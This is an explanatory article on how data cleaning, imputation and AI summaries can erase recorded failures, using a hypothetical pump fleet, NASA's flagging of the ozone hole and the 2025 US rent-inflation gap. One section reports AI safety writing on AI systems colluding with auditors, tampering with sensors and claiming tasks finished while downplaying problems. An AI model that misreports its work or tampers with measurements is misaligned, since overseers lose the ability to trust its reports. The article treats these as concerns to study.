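# How automated data cleaning and AI summaries can hide failures that the raw data recorded

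## How a report can lose what the data recorded

Hospitals, statistics offices and power networks collect far more measurements than anyone in them can read, so the people in charge rely on indicators. An indicator is a figure or short statement used to judge how something is going, such as an inflation rate or the words "cleanliness: spotless" on a hotel's page. Indicators are made from raw data, the earliest stored record of an observation, before any filtering, gap-filling or rewording. A pipeline is the ordered series of steps that turns raw data into an indicator or a written summary.

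Nearly every useful step in a data pipeline is lossy, meaning that nobody can reconstruct its input from its output. For example, you can't recover 100 temperature readings from their average. This loss is usually intended, since anyone who wants every number can open the raw file, but it does harm when it removes the evidence of a failure. Conventional software has summarized data this way for decades, and AI systems now do much of this work too, including writing the final report. Any of these steps can remove the evidence without anyone intending it.

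### From the sensor to the headline

An imaginary company runs pumps at 100 sites. A sensor at each site measures the pump's temperature once a day, and the safe limit is 70 degrees. One day, 94 pumps run at 50 degrees and the other six, which are failing, run at 80. Heat has already destroyed the sensors at four of those six sites, so those four send no reading. The raw file therefore holds 94 readings of 50, two of 80 and four blanks. One of the readings of 80 comes from site 41.

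The file first goes through an anomaly filter, a rule or model that flags or removes readings outside an expected range. Such filters are useful because a loose wire can register as 800 degrees, and one such value would raise the average of 100 sites by more than seven degrees. A common rule removes any reading more than three standard deviations from the mean, where the standard deviation measures how widely the readings scatter. The 96 readings in the file have a mean of 50.6 and a standard deviation of 4.3, so the filter accepts anything between about 38 and 63 degrees. It removes site 41's reading and the other reading of 80. It would remove any reading over the safety limit, because the limit is above the accepted range.

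Suppose that a share p of the reporting sites is failing, that all the healthy sites report the same temperature, and that all the failing ones report the same higher temperature. Each failing reading then lies √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations from the mean, whatever the two temperatures are. For two failing sites out of 96, the distance is 6.9. If all six failing sites had reported, it would have been 4.0, and the filter would have removed all six readings. The distance falls to 3 when a tenth of the reporting sites are failing, and above that share the filter keeps the hot readings. Real readings scatter, which makes the cut-off less exact, but the filter still tends to delete failures when they are rare and keep them when they are common. A broadly similar range check once flagged the Antarctic ozone hole as unreliable data.

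The table now has six gaps. Many statistical programs drop any case with a gap, which can itself distort the results. Pipelines therefore often fill gaps with estimates, which is called imputation. One form, carry-forward, repeats the last value collected, as if nothing had changed. The pump company instead uses the mean of the surviving readings, which is 50. Site 41 now has a temperature of 50 degrees that its sensor never measured. Dead sensors caused four of the gaps and the filter caused two, but the filled table doesn't show either cause. All 100 values are now identical, so their standard deviation is zero. If tomorrow's filter takes its expected range from today's cleaned table, that range will have no width.

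Aggregation, which combines many values into a few, then produces the figures for the report: a mean of 50.0 degrees, no sites over the limit, and data 100% complete. The mean would have been a poor alarm even with perfect data, because the true mean of the 100 pumps is 51.8 degrees, well below 70, and 100 healthy pumps at 51.8 would give the same figure. The count of sites over the limit should have revealed the problem, but by this point the data contained no readings over the limit.

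Finally, a language model turns the figures into a narrative summary, a prose account of data or documents. The summary might read, "All 100 sites operated within limits, at an average of 50 degrees." This accurately describes the cleaned table that the model received, so a checker who compares the two will find no omissions, which are important things in the source that the summary leaves out. Recall, the share of the important events in the source that the summary reports, depends heavily on which source the checker uses. The raw file contains two important events and the summary reports neither, so its recall against that file is zero out of two.

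| | Report | Raw file | The pumps themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean temperature | 50.0 | 50.6, from 96 sites | 51.8 |
| Sites over 70 degrees | 0% | 2 over, 4 unknown | 6% |
| Sites with a reading | 100% | 96% | 96% |

### Why no later step can restore the reading

Suppose a second company has 100 pumps that all run at 50 degrees, and all its sensors work. Its cleaned table would be identical to the first company's. Any program that receives only the cleaned table would have to give the same answer for both companies, so it would be wrong about one of them.

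Information theory has a general version of this argument, the data processing inequality. The introductory text *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) builds it from mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In symbols, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Let X be the true condition of the pumps, Y the raw file and Z the report. The pipeline computes the report from the raw file alone, so Z = g(Y) for some function g. The inequality is then:

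I(X, Z) ≤ I(X, Y)

In words, the report cannot contain more information about the pumps than the raw file did. The proof takes two lines. One can split what the raw file and the report together reveal about the pumps in two ways, depending on which of them one reads first:

I(X, Z) + I(X, Y|Z) = I(X, Y) + I(X, Z|Y)

The last term is zero, because a person who holds the raw file can compute the report and learns nothing new from reading it. That leaves I(X, Y) = I(X, Z) + I(X, Y|Z), and since mutual information is never negative, the inequality follows. The term I(X, Y|Z) measures the loss, because it is how much someone who has already read the report could still learn about X from the raw file.

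With six pump failures in 100, the uncertainty about whether a given site is failing is about 0.33 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Every failing site has either an 80 or a blank in the raw file, and no healthy site has either. An engineer who knew that only overheating makes these sensors stop reporting could therefore resolve all 0.33 bits. In the cleaned table every site has the same value, so no information remains about which sites are failing. The inequality applies at each step, so a better language model at the end of the pipeline cannot recover what the filter at the start removed.

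The theorem assumes that no outside information is added during processing. An engineer who phones site 41 can recover what the filter removed, and so can an analyst who merges the maintenance log into the table. An imputation model trained on data from other pumps also adds outside information, but only about how pumps usually behave, so it is little help when one behaves unusually.

Mutual information also assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, which makes the theorem seem stricter than it is in practice. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message, which in principle contains everything the plain text does but which a person can't use until someone decrypts it. They define usable information as how much the data can improve an observer's predictions when the observer is limited to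 a certain set of methods. Processing can increase information by that measure. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make a similar argument with AlphaZero, a program that learnt to play chess at a superhuman level from the rules alone. The classical measures imply that it learnt next to nothing, which is plainly wrong. They propose measuring the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, which computation can also increase.

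None of this can recover the raw file for site 41. More than one raw file could have produced the same cleaned table, so no amount of computing power can identify the original from the table. Decryption avoids this problem because the scrambled text still determines the message.

### Three kinds of missing data

The two deleted readings are still in the raw file, but the four blanks are harder to interpret because their meaning depends on why the values are missing. Statisticians classify missing data using a scheme that goes back to Donald Rubin, which *Incompleteness of Electronic Health Records* states in three short formulas. Here M stands for whether a value is missing, O for the observed data and U for the unobserved values.

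Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) when P(M | O, U) = P(M), meaning that the chance of a gap does not depend on any of the values. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates this with a weighing scale whose batteries have run out. The gaps leave fewer readings, but those that remain are still a fair sample.

Data are confusingly called missing at random (MAR) when P(M | O, U) = P(M | O), meaning that the chance of a gap varies only with things that are on record. For example, the weighing scale may fail more often on a soft surface than on a hard one. If someone noted the surface each time, an analyst can compare readings within each surface type and correct for the difference. Similarly, an old radio network might drop more pump readings than a new one, and an analyst could correct for this using a list of which sites use which network.

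Data are missing not at random (MNAR) when the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself, even after accounting for all the recorded data. Formally, P(M | O, U) ≠ P(M | O), where M indicates which values are missing, O is the recorded data and U is the missing values. The pumps are a clear example, because all 94 healthy sites reported but four of the six failing ones did not. An analyst who treats the gaps as random will divide the two hot readings by the 96 sites that reported and get a failure rate of 2.1%, about a third of the true 6%.

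An analyst generally cannot tell from the file which kind of gap it is. If four pumps send no readings, the raw file is the same whether they were at 50 degrees or 80. A test can rule out the first kind by showing that gaps are associated with something on record, such as the radio network, but distinguishing the second kind from the third would require the missing values.

The analyst can still use the raw file to bound the failure rate. Two of the 100 sites are over the limit if all four silent pumps are healthy, and six are if all four are overheating, so the rate is between 2% and 6%, whatever the reason the sensors stopped. In general, with n sites, k recorded over the limit and m missing, the rate lies between k/n and (k + m)/n. Econometricians call this approach partial identification. Bounding the mean temperature requires an assumption, because a silent pump could in principle be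 at any temperature. If the analyst assumes the silent pumps are between 50 and 80 degrees, the mean is between 50.6 and 51.8.

The bounds also show how each step changes the result. With the filter alone, the table has 94 readings of 50 and six gaps, so the minimum failure rate falls from 2% to 0% while the maximum stays at 6%. With imputation alone, the two readings of 80 remain but the four blanks become ordinary temperatures, so the maximum falls from 6% to 2% and the rate appears to be exactly 2%. Using both steps gives a failure rate of 0%, with no sign that the raw data supported only a range.

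Keeping a record of which values were missing takes little extra work. *Missing data in ecology* sets out the standard notation, in which a second table of ones and zeros marks which values were observed and which are missing. A pipeline that passes this second table along can fill every gap and still report how many there were. The pump company counted the cells after imputation, when a figure of "100% complete" was almost guaranteed.

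### Loss and tampering

The pump company's report lost two readings of 80 that the raw file still holds, although nobody lied and each step worked as its designers intended. Such loss differs from tampering, which means deliberately altering a sensor, a record or a processing step to hide a failure. A site manager who moves the sensor to a cool wall is tampering, and so is an analyst who types 50 over an 80.

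Suppose the analyst deletes the two hot readings by hand to protect a bonus, then fills the gaps in the usual way. The report is identical to the one produced with the automated filter: 50.0 degrees, none over the limit, 100% complete. It doesn't show whether the analyst or the filter removed the readings, and the pumps are in the same condition either way. Trusting the staff's honesty should therefore reassure someone who sees only the report much less than it might seem, because honest staff using a three-standard-deviation filter would have sent the same report.

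A similar problem comes up in research on training AI systems. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), considers a model that predicts sensor readings that look good. They might look good because all is well or because something has tampered with the sensors. Since the readings may be the same in both cases, ARC has looked for training methods that examine how the readings came about, because tampering works by a different mechanism from the one that normally makes readings look good.

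For anyone correcting a report, which record changed matters more than whether someone meant to deceive. If the report lost something the data recorded, the raw file is intact, and someone can recompute the figures from it. The same is true if a dishonest analyst altered only the filter. If somebody altered the sensor or the raw file, recomputing will reproduce the false figure, and only new evidence will help, such as a visit to a random sample of sites. Intent still matters because a person with something to hide, unlike a fixed rule, will adapt to the audit.

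### AI systems that report on their own work

The pump company's pipeline only described the pumps, but AI systems may come to both run an activity and produce the reports by which people judge it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an early statement of this wider concern in 2019 in *What failure looks like*. Machine learning is good at goals that are easy to measure, and Christiano contrasts "reducing reported crimes" with "actually preventing crime". Under enough pressure on the measured goal, the two diverge, and in his scenario law enforcement ends up hiding information about its own failures and suppressing complaints. His later *Another (outer) alignment failure story* extends the problem to the reporting systems. A factory colludes with its automated auditors to report strong quarterly results with no revenue behind them. People respond by auditing the auditors and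 adding cameras, but in time machines build the sensors, communications and accounts, all with the aim that no trouble is ever reported. The story ends with outright tampering, as the machines seize the sensors. Christiano presents it as a case that goes worse than expected, and much of what happens before the ending requires no deceit.

The recent versions of this concern rely even less on deceit. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies serve people largely because they need people's labour. If AI replaces that labour, GDP could grow fast and the economy "might appear to be thriving by traditional metrics" while people gradually lose influence over it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, applies the concern to safety research. It argues that AI agents that are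 not trying to sabotage anything could still produce a badly misleading assessment of whether the next model is safe. Some errors would be in individual pieces of research. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so those that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Other errors would arise when results are combined. Ten sound papers can mislead together if they all rest on one doubtful assumption and the assessor counts them as independent. Milder behaviour of this kind is already visible. Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) describes models that skip the harder parts of a large task, announce that they have finished and "downplay or fail to mention problems". When asked directly whether they completed the instructions, they typically admit at once that they did not. Greenblatt doubts that this is intentional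 sabotage. He put the chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year at about 70%, but expected it to last on work that is very hard to check.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the long-range scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. The strongest reply to the concern about reporting doesn't depend on those forecasts. It is that automated processing also finds signals that people miss, which is surely right. A program can check 100 temperature sensors minute by minute, which no engineer does, and it might detect that four of them stopped reporting just after their readings began to climb. The top of the 2-to-6% range would then be the best guess. This kind of processing makes information already in the data usable, as Xu and colleagues describe, but it works only if the program gets the raw file. When a system processes the data used to judge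 it, much depends on who chooses the measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI agents that repair faults such as deception and sycophancy in other models, and it judges each repair by benchmarks fixed in advance. The agents raised scores on several safety benchmarks while largely preserving the models' general ability. Bowkis and colleagues expect that agents will eventually devise such measures themselves, and that a flaw in one of them would then spread to all the research that optimises against it.

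## Satellite software that flagged the Antarctic ozone hole as unreliable data

The software NASA used in the 1980s to measure ozone from space is a famous counterpart to the pump company's filter. In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that the layer of ozone high in the atmosphere, which absorbs ultraviolet light from the sun, was thinning dramatically each spring over their station at Halley Bay. NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone since 1978, so people wondered why NASA hadn't reported the loss first. In *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, an account from inside the agency, Bhartia and McPeters (2018) say that the software only flagged the low readings, though it is popularly believed to have deleted them as errors. They say that NASA staff noticed the flags almost at once, but that wrong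 data from the ground then delayed the team.

### How the software turned light into ozone

Scientists measure the ozone above a place in Dobson units. One unit is enough ozone to form a layer of pure gas a hundredth of a millimetre thick at 0°C and normal surface pressure. The global average is about 300 units, or 3 mm, according to *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a school textbook chapter from the Lawrence Hall of Science.

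The satellite's mapping instrument, TOMS, measured ultraviolet sunlight scattered back from the Earth in six wavelength bands. Ozone absorbs some wavelengths more strongly than others, so when there is less ozone, more of the strongly absorbed light returns. Calculating ozone from this light is difficult because a small error in the measured light can cause a large error in the result, so scientists usually restrict the possible answers in advance. The software of about 1984 used 21 standard profiles, which were typical curves of how ozone varies with height. Scientists had built them mainly from balloon measurements for lower altitudes and from ground-based, rocket and satellite measurements for higher ones. The software estimated the ozone by comparing the measured light with the amounts calculated for these profiles.

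Total ozone in the 21 profiles ran from 200 to 650 units. The method works well when the real atmosphere resembles one of the profiles but becomes unreliable far outside that range. The software therefore flagged any result below 180 units. Richard McPeters defended this limit in a letter printed in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990). TOMS made about 50 million measurements a year, and coding and transmission errors inevitably spoiled some of them. Nobody had reported a reliable value below 180 before 1983.

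The profiles and the limit were both based on what scientists already knew. As Bhartia and McPeters explain, researchers expected industrial chemicals to reduce global ozone by only about 1% per decade, with the first signs appearing about 40 km up. A spring in which about half the ozone over Antarctica disappeared was far outside what they expected, so the software flagged it just as it would flag readings from a broken sensor. Any filter built from past data has this weakness, including a language model asked which values in a table look wrong. The flag was still partly justified, because the software had no suitable profile for such thin ozone. The exact number was therefore doubtful, even though the ozone really was low.

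NASA's check had one advantage over the pump company's because its limit stayed at 180 units instead of moving with each day's readings. As the hole grew, the check flagged more and more readings.

### From the first flags to the announcement

The hole first became deep enough to cross the limit in October 1983, but nobody at NASA could see this at the time. Contamination had damaged the satellite's two ultraviolet instruments within a year of launch, and the team had only recently found a way to correct for it. Computers were slow, there were no digital links for the data, and processing ran about nine months late. Bhartia and McPeters say the team processed the October data in June 1984. McPeters's 1990 letter gives the date as July, and the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know?*, says the processing began in August. In all three accounts, the team noticed a jump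 in the number of flags.

The team first suspected the satellite, which was in its sixth year but had been designed to last one. They soon ruled out a malfunction and looked for a ground measurement to compare with its readings. The international archive had data from the US station at the South Pole, a trusted reference for checking satellites. The station's data showed about 300 Dobson units of ozone for October 1983, while the satellite's showed less than 180.

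The station's figures were wrong. Komhyr, Grass and Leonard (1986), in *Total ozone decrease at South Pole, Antarctica, 1964–1985*, found a long-term decline of roughly 20% at the station, largest in October and November. McPeters's letter quotes them as calling the data from the last three months of 1983 "erroneous and uncorrectable" because the observers had used the wrong wavelengths. Farman, who knew this type of instrument well, doubted that explanation. In the American Institute of Physics' *Interview of Joseph Farman* (1999), he suggested that the mistake would have given meaningless values instead of plausible ones. Whatever the cause, the error was especially harmful because it produced the number everyone expected, whereas a reading of 600 units would probably have led someone to check the instrument.

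The British Antarctic Survey had better evidence from Halley, but it did not reach the satellite team. The Survey did not send its data to the archive. Farman told the American Institute of Physics that his group preferred to rework its figures before releasing them, and conceded that it had perhaps been a little lazy. Shanklin wrote to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites confirmed values of around 200 units at Halley. His letter went to a centre that worked with balloons and rockets, and Bhartia and McPeters know of no record that anyone passed it to the satellite team. The team had not yet processed the data, so it could not have answered him then.

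Human experts also tended to treat low ozone readings as faults. The Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi presented unusually low values from Syowa station at a conference in 1984. According to a reader's comment under Schmidt's article, people there told him to check his calibration. Farman first responded to Shanklin's falling October averages by asking whether the instrument had changed. He was convinced only after going back to the individual observations, which showed that ozone was now much lower after the dark polar winter than before it. This had not happened in the earlier years of the record.

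In October 1984 the South Pole station sent its data directly to NASA, and this time the data agreed with the satellite. The team submitted a conference abstract in December. Farman recalled sending the British paper to *Nature* on Christmas Eve, and it appeared in May 1985. At the conference in Prague that August, Pawan Bhartia showed NASA's first map of the hole. The map showed that the loss extended across the continent, which no single ground station could have detected.

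The October 1983 measurements took 22 months to reach an audience: eight in the processing backlog, four waiting for usable ground data, two before the team submitted the abstract, and eight more until the conference. Bhartia and McPeters attribute a delay of a few months to the lack of validation data, which fits these dates but explains only a small part of the total. Bhartia told Hansen (2012), in an interview in *Discovering the ozone hole*, that the team was already highly confident by December 1984. If it had published quickly then, it could have been first.

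### The story that software deleted the data

Teachers still use the popular version. The slides *Introduction to Data Mining* by Tan, Steinbach and colleagues (2021) say that a computer program treated the low values as outliers and "discarded" them. Guidotti's *Anomaly & Outliers Detection* (2025) repeats this almost word for word for students at the University of Pisa. The Lawrence Hall of Science's chapter says that NASA told its computer to ignore readings outside the expected range and found them only after the British paper appeared. Slides from the University of British Columbia give a milder version in which an algorithm "flagged and filtered out" the hole. *Finding the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, in the teaching library OzDASL, notes that the story is a common cautionary tale about outliers and refers students to Pukelsheim's article. In the letter printed in that article, McPeters traces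 the myth to the television programme *NOVA*, on which a NASA colleague who was not directly involved in the processing gave a wrong answer.

The claim that NASA deleted the data is false. Even Farman, the agency's sharpest critic, said "at least they didn't delete it" in a British Library interview that a reader quotes under Schmidt's article. The claim that NASA looked only after May 1985 conflicts with the December abstract, a copy of which Schmidt added to his article. The abstract's title refers to "anomalously small ozone densities" in October 1983 and 1984. The British team did not send its paper to *Nature* until Christmas Eve, so that paper is very unlikely to have prompted NASA's abstract.

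Farman disputed that NASA was paying attention. He told the British Library that the software was flagging about 70% of the October data and "no-one was looking at it". In his view, someone had forgotten to make the system report how much data it was setting aside each month. He complained that agencies would spend millions on a satellite but wouldn't pay one person to look at the data.

Bhartia and McPeters say the opposite, that data managers found the problem within hours and analysed it within days. Schmidt had often told the popular story himself, but after reading statements by the NASA scientists he concluded that they had noticed and investigated the flags. Steve Norton, who interviewed Farman for the American Institute of Physics, had heard much the same from the head of the processing team. All of this testimony comes from the team, and its members' dates for the processing differ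 by a month. The abstract is good evidence that they knew by December 1984. Their claim to have noticed within hours is plausible but rests on their memories, and it means within hours of processing, when the readings were already eight months old.

An earlier episode gives Farman's complaint some support. In *Discovering the ozone hole*, Kleespies (2015) recalls joining the ozone team in 1977 and being asked to map where its software had failed on data from an older satellite, Nimbus 4. One type of failure was an ozone value below a limit that Kleespies remembers as 200 units. In the 1970–71 data, these failures were mostly over Antarctica. Senior scientists discussed the map for most of an hour without resolving the matter, and apparently nobody followed it up. Kleespies now considers the map an early sign of ozone destruction. Bhartia and McPeters are more cautious, saying that the satellite's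 very low values could at the time have been either real or measurement errors.

### Why NASA could recover the readings

NASA had kept the measurements of light, which did not depend on the 21 profiles, so once the team believed the low values, it could change the software and run it again. It had no balloon profiles for such thin ozone, so it extrapolated linearly from the existing ones. For example, it could estimate a 150-unit profile by doubling the 200-unit profile and subtracting the 250-unit profile at each height. Later balloon flights showed that the resulting profiles had the wrong shape in the lower stratosphere. However, Bhartia and McPeters compared the 1985 maps with later ones and report that the errors in total ozone were not large.

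The South Pole station's data could not be fixed this way. Its observers had apparently measured the wrong wavelengths, so the raw data lacked the information needed to correct the error. The team needed new measurements, which it got a year later.

NASA sorts its satellite data into numbered levels, with higher numbers for more processing. McPeters, Bhartia and colleagues (1996), in *Nimbus–7 Total Ozone Mapping Spectrometer (TOMS) Data Products User's Guide*, describe three of them. They correspond roughly to stages of the pump company's pipeline:

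| | Satellite ozone data | Pump company |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Uncalibrated light measurements, with time and place | Raw file |
| Level 2 | Calibrated data and an ozone estimate for each spot viewed | Table of individual temperatures |
| Level 3 | Averages over cells of a map grid | Figures in the report |

Level 1 includes information NASA adds on terrain, snow and clouds, so it is not perfectly raw. But it keeps the light measurements separate from the ozone estimates, and a mistake in the estimates therefore doesn't damage the evidence needed to correct them. NASA also gives the public more than the averages. Its catalogue page *Stratospheric Chemistry* lists both the daily Level 3 grid and the Level 2 data, in which a measurement taken directly below the satellite covers a spot about 50 km across.

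When the software improves, NASA reprocesses old data as well as new. Versions 1 to 3 of the ozone software were only for development. Version 4 data came out in 1982, and Version 5 replaced them in 1985. Version 6 followed in 1990 and Version 7 in 1996, by which time the archive covered the satellite's full 14.5 years of measurements. NASA later produced Version 8.

This reprocessing recovered the hole and also improved the calibration of the data. After contamination damaged the instruments, an international panel had judged them unsuitable for tracking the small ozone changes that models predicted. Years of work on how the instrument had aged reduced the long-term calibration uncertainty in Version 7 to ±1.5%. That is still more than the 1% per decade change that scientists had once expected, but far smaller than the loss over Antarctica. McPeters and colleagues tell researchers to use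 Version 7 instead of earlier releases in all future studies. The official ozone value for a given day in 1983 can therefore change long after the measurement, so anyone who quotes one should also give the version number.

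## US inflation figures after the missing rent survey of October 2025

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) produces the Consumer Price Index (CPI), the best-known measure of US inflation. It collected no survey prices for October 2025 because the federal government was shut down from October 1 to November 12. NASA could correct its ozone figures from the measurements of light it had kept, but BLS had no October survey prices to go back to. BLS software filled the gap in the rent data by repeating the last rents collected, a method called carry-forward, so the index showed no change in rents that month. Annual inflation came out slightly too low until the following April. The software applied a fixed rule, not AI, and BLS disclosed the gap, so economists spotted the problem on the day the figures came out.

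### How the index measures rent

BLS's *Measuring Price Change in the CPI* describes the index's two main housing components. Rent of primary residence covers tenants and made up 7.8% of the index in December 2025. Owners' equivalent rent, which is what homeowners would have to pay to rent their own homes, made up another 26.2%. BLS estimates both from the same sample of rented homes, but for owners' equivalent rent it gives more weight to homes that resemble owner-occupied ones.

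BLS divides the sample into six panels and surveys each panel twice a year. One panel answers in January and July, another in February and August, and so on. Most rents stay fixed for the length of a lease, so asking less often costs little and lets BLS cover more homes. Each month, BLS compares the current panel's average rent, R(t), with the same panel's average six months earlier, after adjusting for changes such as an extra bedroom or an ageing building. It takes the sixth root of the ratio as the change for one month:

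index this month = index last month × (R(t) / R(t − 6))^(1/6)

For example, if a panel's rents have risen by 1.8% in six months, the index rises by about 0.3%.

Many homes don't respond in a given month, and BLS has a standing procedure for them. Loewenstein, Montag and Verbrugge (2026), in *Nonresponse Imputations and Related Measurement Issues in the CPI for Shelter*, explain that the software takes the home's rent from six months earlier and adjusts it by the average change among homes in the same city with similar rents. If too few of those homes have data, the software widens the comparison, to the whole city if necessary. It carries the old rent forward only as a last resort, when there is nothing to compare with.

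BLS collected no new rents in October 2025, so the software used the last resort for the whole panel. *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* confirms that BLS copied the panel's rents from April into October. The ratio in the formula and its sixth root were therefore exactly 1, and the rent index stayed at its September value of 438.212. The shutdown stopped collection regardless of a home's rent, so the data were missing completely at random, usually the least harmful kind of gap. The result was still biased because rents were rising and the rule held them constant.

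### Why the error lasted until April

BLS also used carry-forward for most other prices, but the missed price changes entered the index sooner. It copied September's prices into October, then compared the prices it collected in November with those copies, so November's change included any change from October. In areas where BLS collects prices only in even months, it copied August's prices and could not make the comparison until December.

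The rent index could not catch up in November because the November survey covers a different panel. BLS compared that panel's rents with its rents in May, got a normal monthly change, and applied it to an index that had missed October's increase. The same thing happened with the next four panels. The monthly changes from November to March were right, but the index stayed too low, and so did the 12-month changes that BLS calculated from it.

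In April 2026 BLS surveyed the missing panel again. It compared the new rents with the stored October values, which were really the rents of April 2025, so the ratio covered 12 months instead of six. If rents grow at a steady monthly rate r, the formula gives:

((1 + r)^12)^(1/6) = (1 + r)^2

April's change therefore included growth from both October and April. The table shows this in the rent index, and its last column gives the range of estimates from other imputation methods that BLS later tested.

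| | Rent index | Change in month | Published 12-month change | 12-month change, other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 438.212 | | 3.40% | 3.40% |
| October (not published at the time) | 438.212 | 0.00% | 3.02% | 3.27–3.56% |
| November | 439.275 | 0.24% | 2.96% | 3.21–3.50% |
| December | 440.667 | 0.32% | 2.92% | 3.17–3.47% |
| January 2026 | 441.718 | 0.24% | 2.84% | 3.09–3.39% |
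| February | 442.157 | 0.10% | 2.68% | 2.93–3.23% |
| March | 442.864 | 0.16% | 2.56% | 2.81–3.11% |
| April | 445.029 | 0.49% | 2.79% | 2.79–2.81% |

The delay made the figures easy to misread. The cost of shelter, a category that also includes hotels, rose by an average of only 0.09% a month from September to November, then by 0.4% in December. In Haver Analytics' *A Dodgy CPI Rent Reading for November* (2026), the economist Joel Prakken warned that December's jump was not the catch-up, which would not come until April. He thought the jump showed that housing inflation was slowing less than the November report had suggested.

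The error will also affect later figures. BLS treats the main CPI as final once it is published, so it will not revise the understated rent levels for November 2025 to March 2026. Twelve-month changes for November 2026 to March 2027 will compare correct levels with these understated ones, so they should overstate rent inflation by about as much as the earlier figures understated it.

### How much inflation the rule hid

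In May 2026 BLS published a test of four other ways to fill the gap. "Backcasting" used November's change for October as well. Interpolation averaged the changes for September and November. A forecast used the average change in the same panel since April 2021. For the most elaborate method, BLS calculated how often rents in the panel had risen, fallen or stayed the same, randomly assigned each home one of those outcomes, and applied the average change for that outcome. BLS ran this method both with and without its adjustment for ageing buildings.

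All four alternatives gave higher inflation than carry-forward. For March 2026, the published 12-month increase in rent was 2.56%, while the alternatives gave 2.81% to 3.11%. For owners' equivalent rent, the published figure was 3.09% and the alternatives gave 3.37% to 3.69%. After the missing panel responded in April, all the methods gave almost the same result.

The weights of the two components give a rough estimate of the effect on overall inflation. With interpolation, the March gaps were 0.27 percentage points for rent and 0.28 for owners' equivalent rent:

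0.078 × 0.27 + 0.262 × 0.28 ≈ 0.09

The highest alternative gives about 0.20 points. BLS had reported overall inflation of 2.7% for the 12 months to November. Adding 0.09 to 0.20 points to the unrounded figure would have raised it to 2.8% or 2.9%. CEPR, a Washington think tank, had estimated an effect of around 0.1 points before the December figures came out.

The April survey suggests the lower estimates for October are more accurate. The rent index rose by 0.49% in April, which includes both the missing October change and April's own. Splitting that evenly gives about 0.24% for October, close to the estimates from backcasting (0.24%) and interpolation (0.26%). The highest alternative estimate for October was 0.53%, which would mean the panel's rents fell slightly over the next six months. The forecast and the random-assignment method both used data since 2021, which includes a period of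 much faster rent increases. For owners' equivalent rent, the same even split gives 0.23%, slightly below all the alternatives. Based on these figures, the effect on overall inflation was about 0.08 percentage points.

The even split is only an assumption, because the April survey shows how much rents rose over the whole year but not how much of the rise came before October. Nobody collected the October rents, so recomputing the inflation figures can only give a range.

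The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland needed October values for the measures of underlying inflation it publishes. Its *Methodological Approach to Interpolating Missing October 2025 CPI Data* (2025) divides the published change from September to November evenly between the two months. This simpler repair is sensible for prices that had caught up by November, but it does not correct the rent figures. The published change in rent already lacked October's increase, so dividing it evenly gives 0.12% a month, half of November's normal increase.

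### Why BLS kept to the rule

BLS gives several reasons for not intervening. Collecting October's data late would have been expensive and would have meant collecting two months of data in two weeks. The results might also have been inaccurate, because the CPI surveys don't rely on people remembering past prices. A new imputation method would have required changes to software that BLS had built and tested for the existing rule, further delaying the November figures. A change that large also needed public notice and a comment period. BLS also feared that people might see a last-minute, untested judgment as manipulation of the data.

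Some people suspected manipulation anyway. Wolf Street's *Today’s Doctored CPI Inflation Release Is Like a Bad Joke* (2025) accused BLS of making up the October data. Most of the criticism was milder. Diane Swonk, chief economist at the accounting firm KPMG, said in Roytburg's *‘This is a wacky number’* (2025) that the October assumption would linger in the index. Joseph Brusuelas of the consulting firm RSM thought it better to admit that nobody knew well enough how prices had moved over the two months. CEPR agreed that reported inflation was too low but attributed this to the missing data, not to a deliberate effort.

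BLS had good reason not to change the official calculation. Its later test produced October rent increases ranging from 0.24% to 0.53%, so the result would have depended heavily on which method it chose in November. Its decision to publish the annual rate without an estimate of the likely error is harder to justify. BLS knew the direction of the error, since its explanation notes that carry-forward can underestimate inflation when prices are generally rising. It could have printed a rough range beside the official figure, but it published the test that supplied such a range only after the April survey had corrected the index.

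BLS disclosed enough for outsiders to find the problem. Its December 18 release, *Consumer Price Index* (2025), states that the agency collected no October survey data and prints dashes for most of that month's values. It also gives the September-to-November change in shelter prices, which was suspiciously small. *November CPI comes in a lot cooler*, by econjared, quotes the inflation analyst Omair Sharif, who worked out that the two-month averages for rent and owners' equivalent rent were possible only if BLS had assumed zero change for October. Bloomberg Government's *‘Swiss Cheese’ CPI Report Raises Doubts About US Price Data* (2025) reported the same day that economists agreed "something was off".

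The explanation was incomplete at first. The BLS notice that Wolf Street quoted on December 18 mentioned only survey data carried forward from September. By December 21, TipsWatch's *What's inside the foggy November inflation report?* (2025) had quoted an explanation that the rents came from April 2025. Economists needed that detail to know when the index would recover, and anyone who also knew about the six panels could use it to predict the jump in April 2026.

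BLS has also left the October gap visible. A year later, its *Table 7. Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (2026) still omitted the 12-month change for nearly every item because BLS had published no October 2025 value to compare with. Gasoline was an exception because BLS had obtained data for it from outside its surveys. CBS News' *Inflation remained elevated in October, CPI report shows* (2026) reported that there was no annual inflation rate for October 2026. Printing the carried-forward values would have filled these gaps, but few readers would have noticed that data were missing.

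### What BLS publishes about imputed prices

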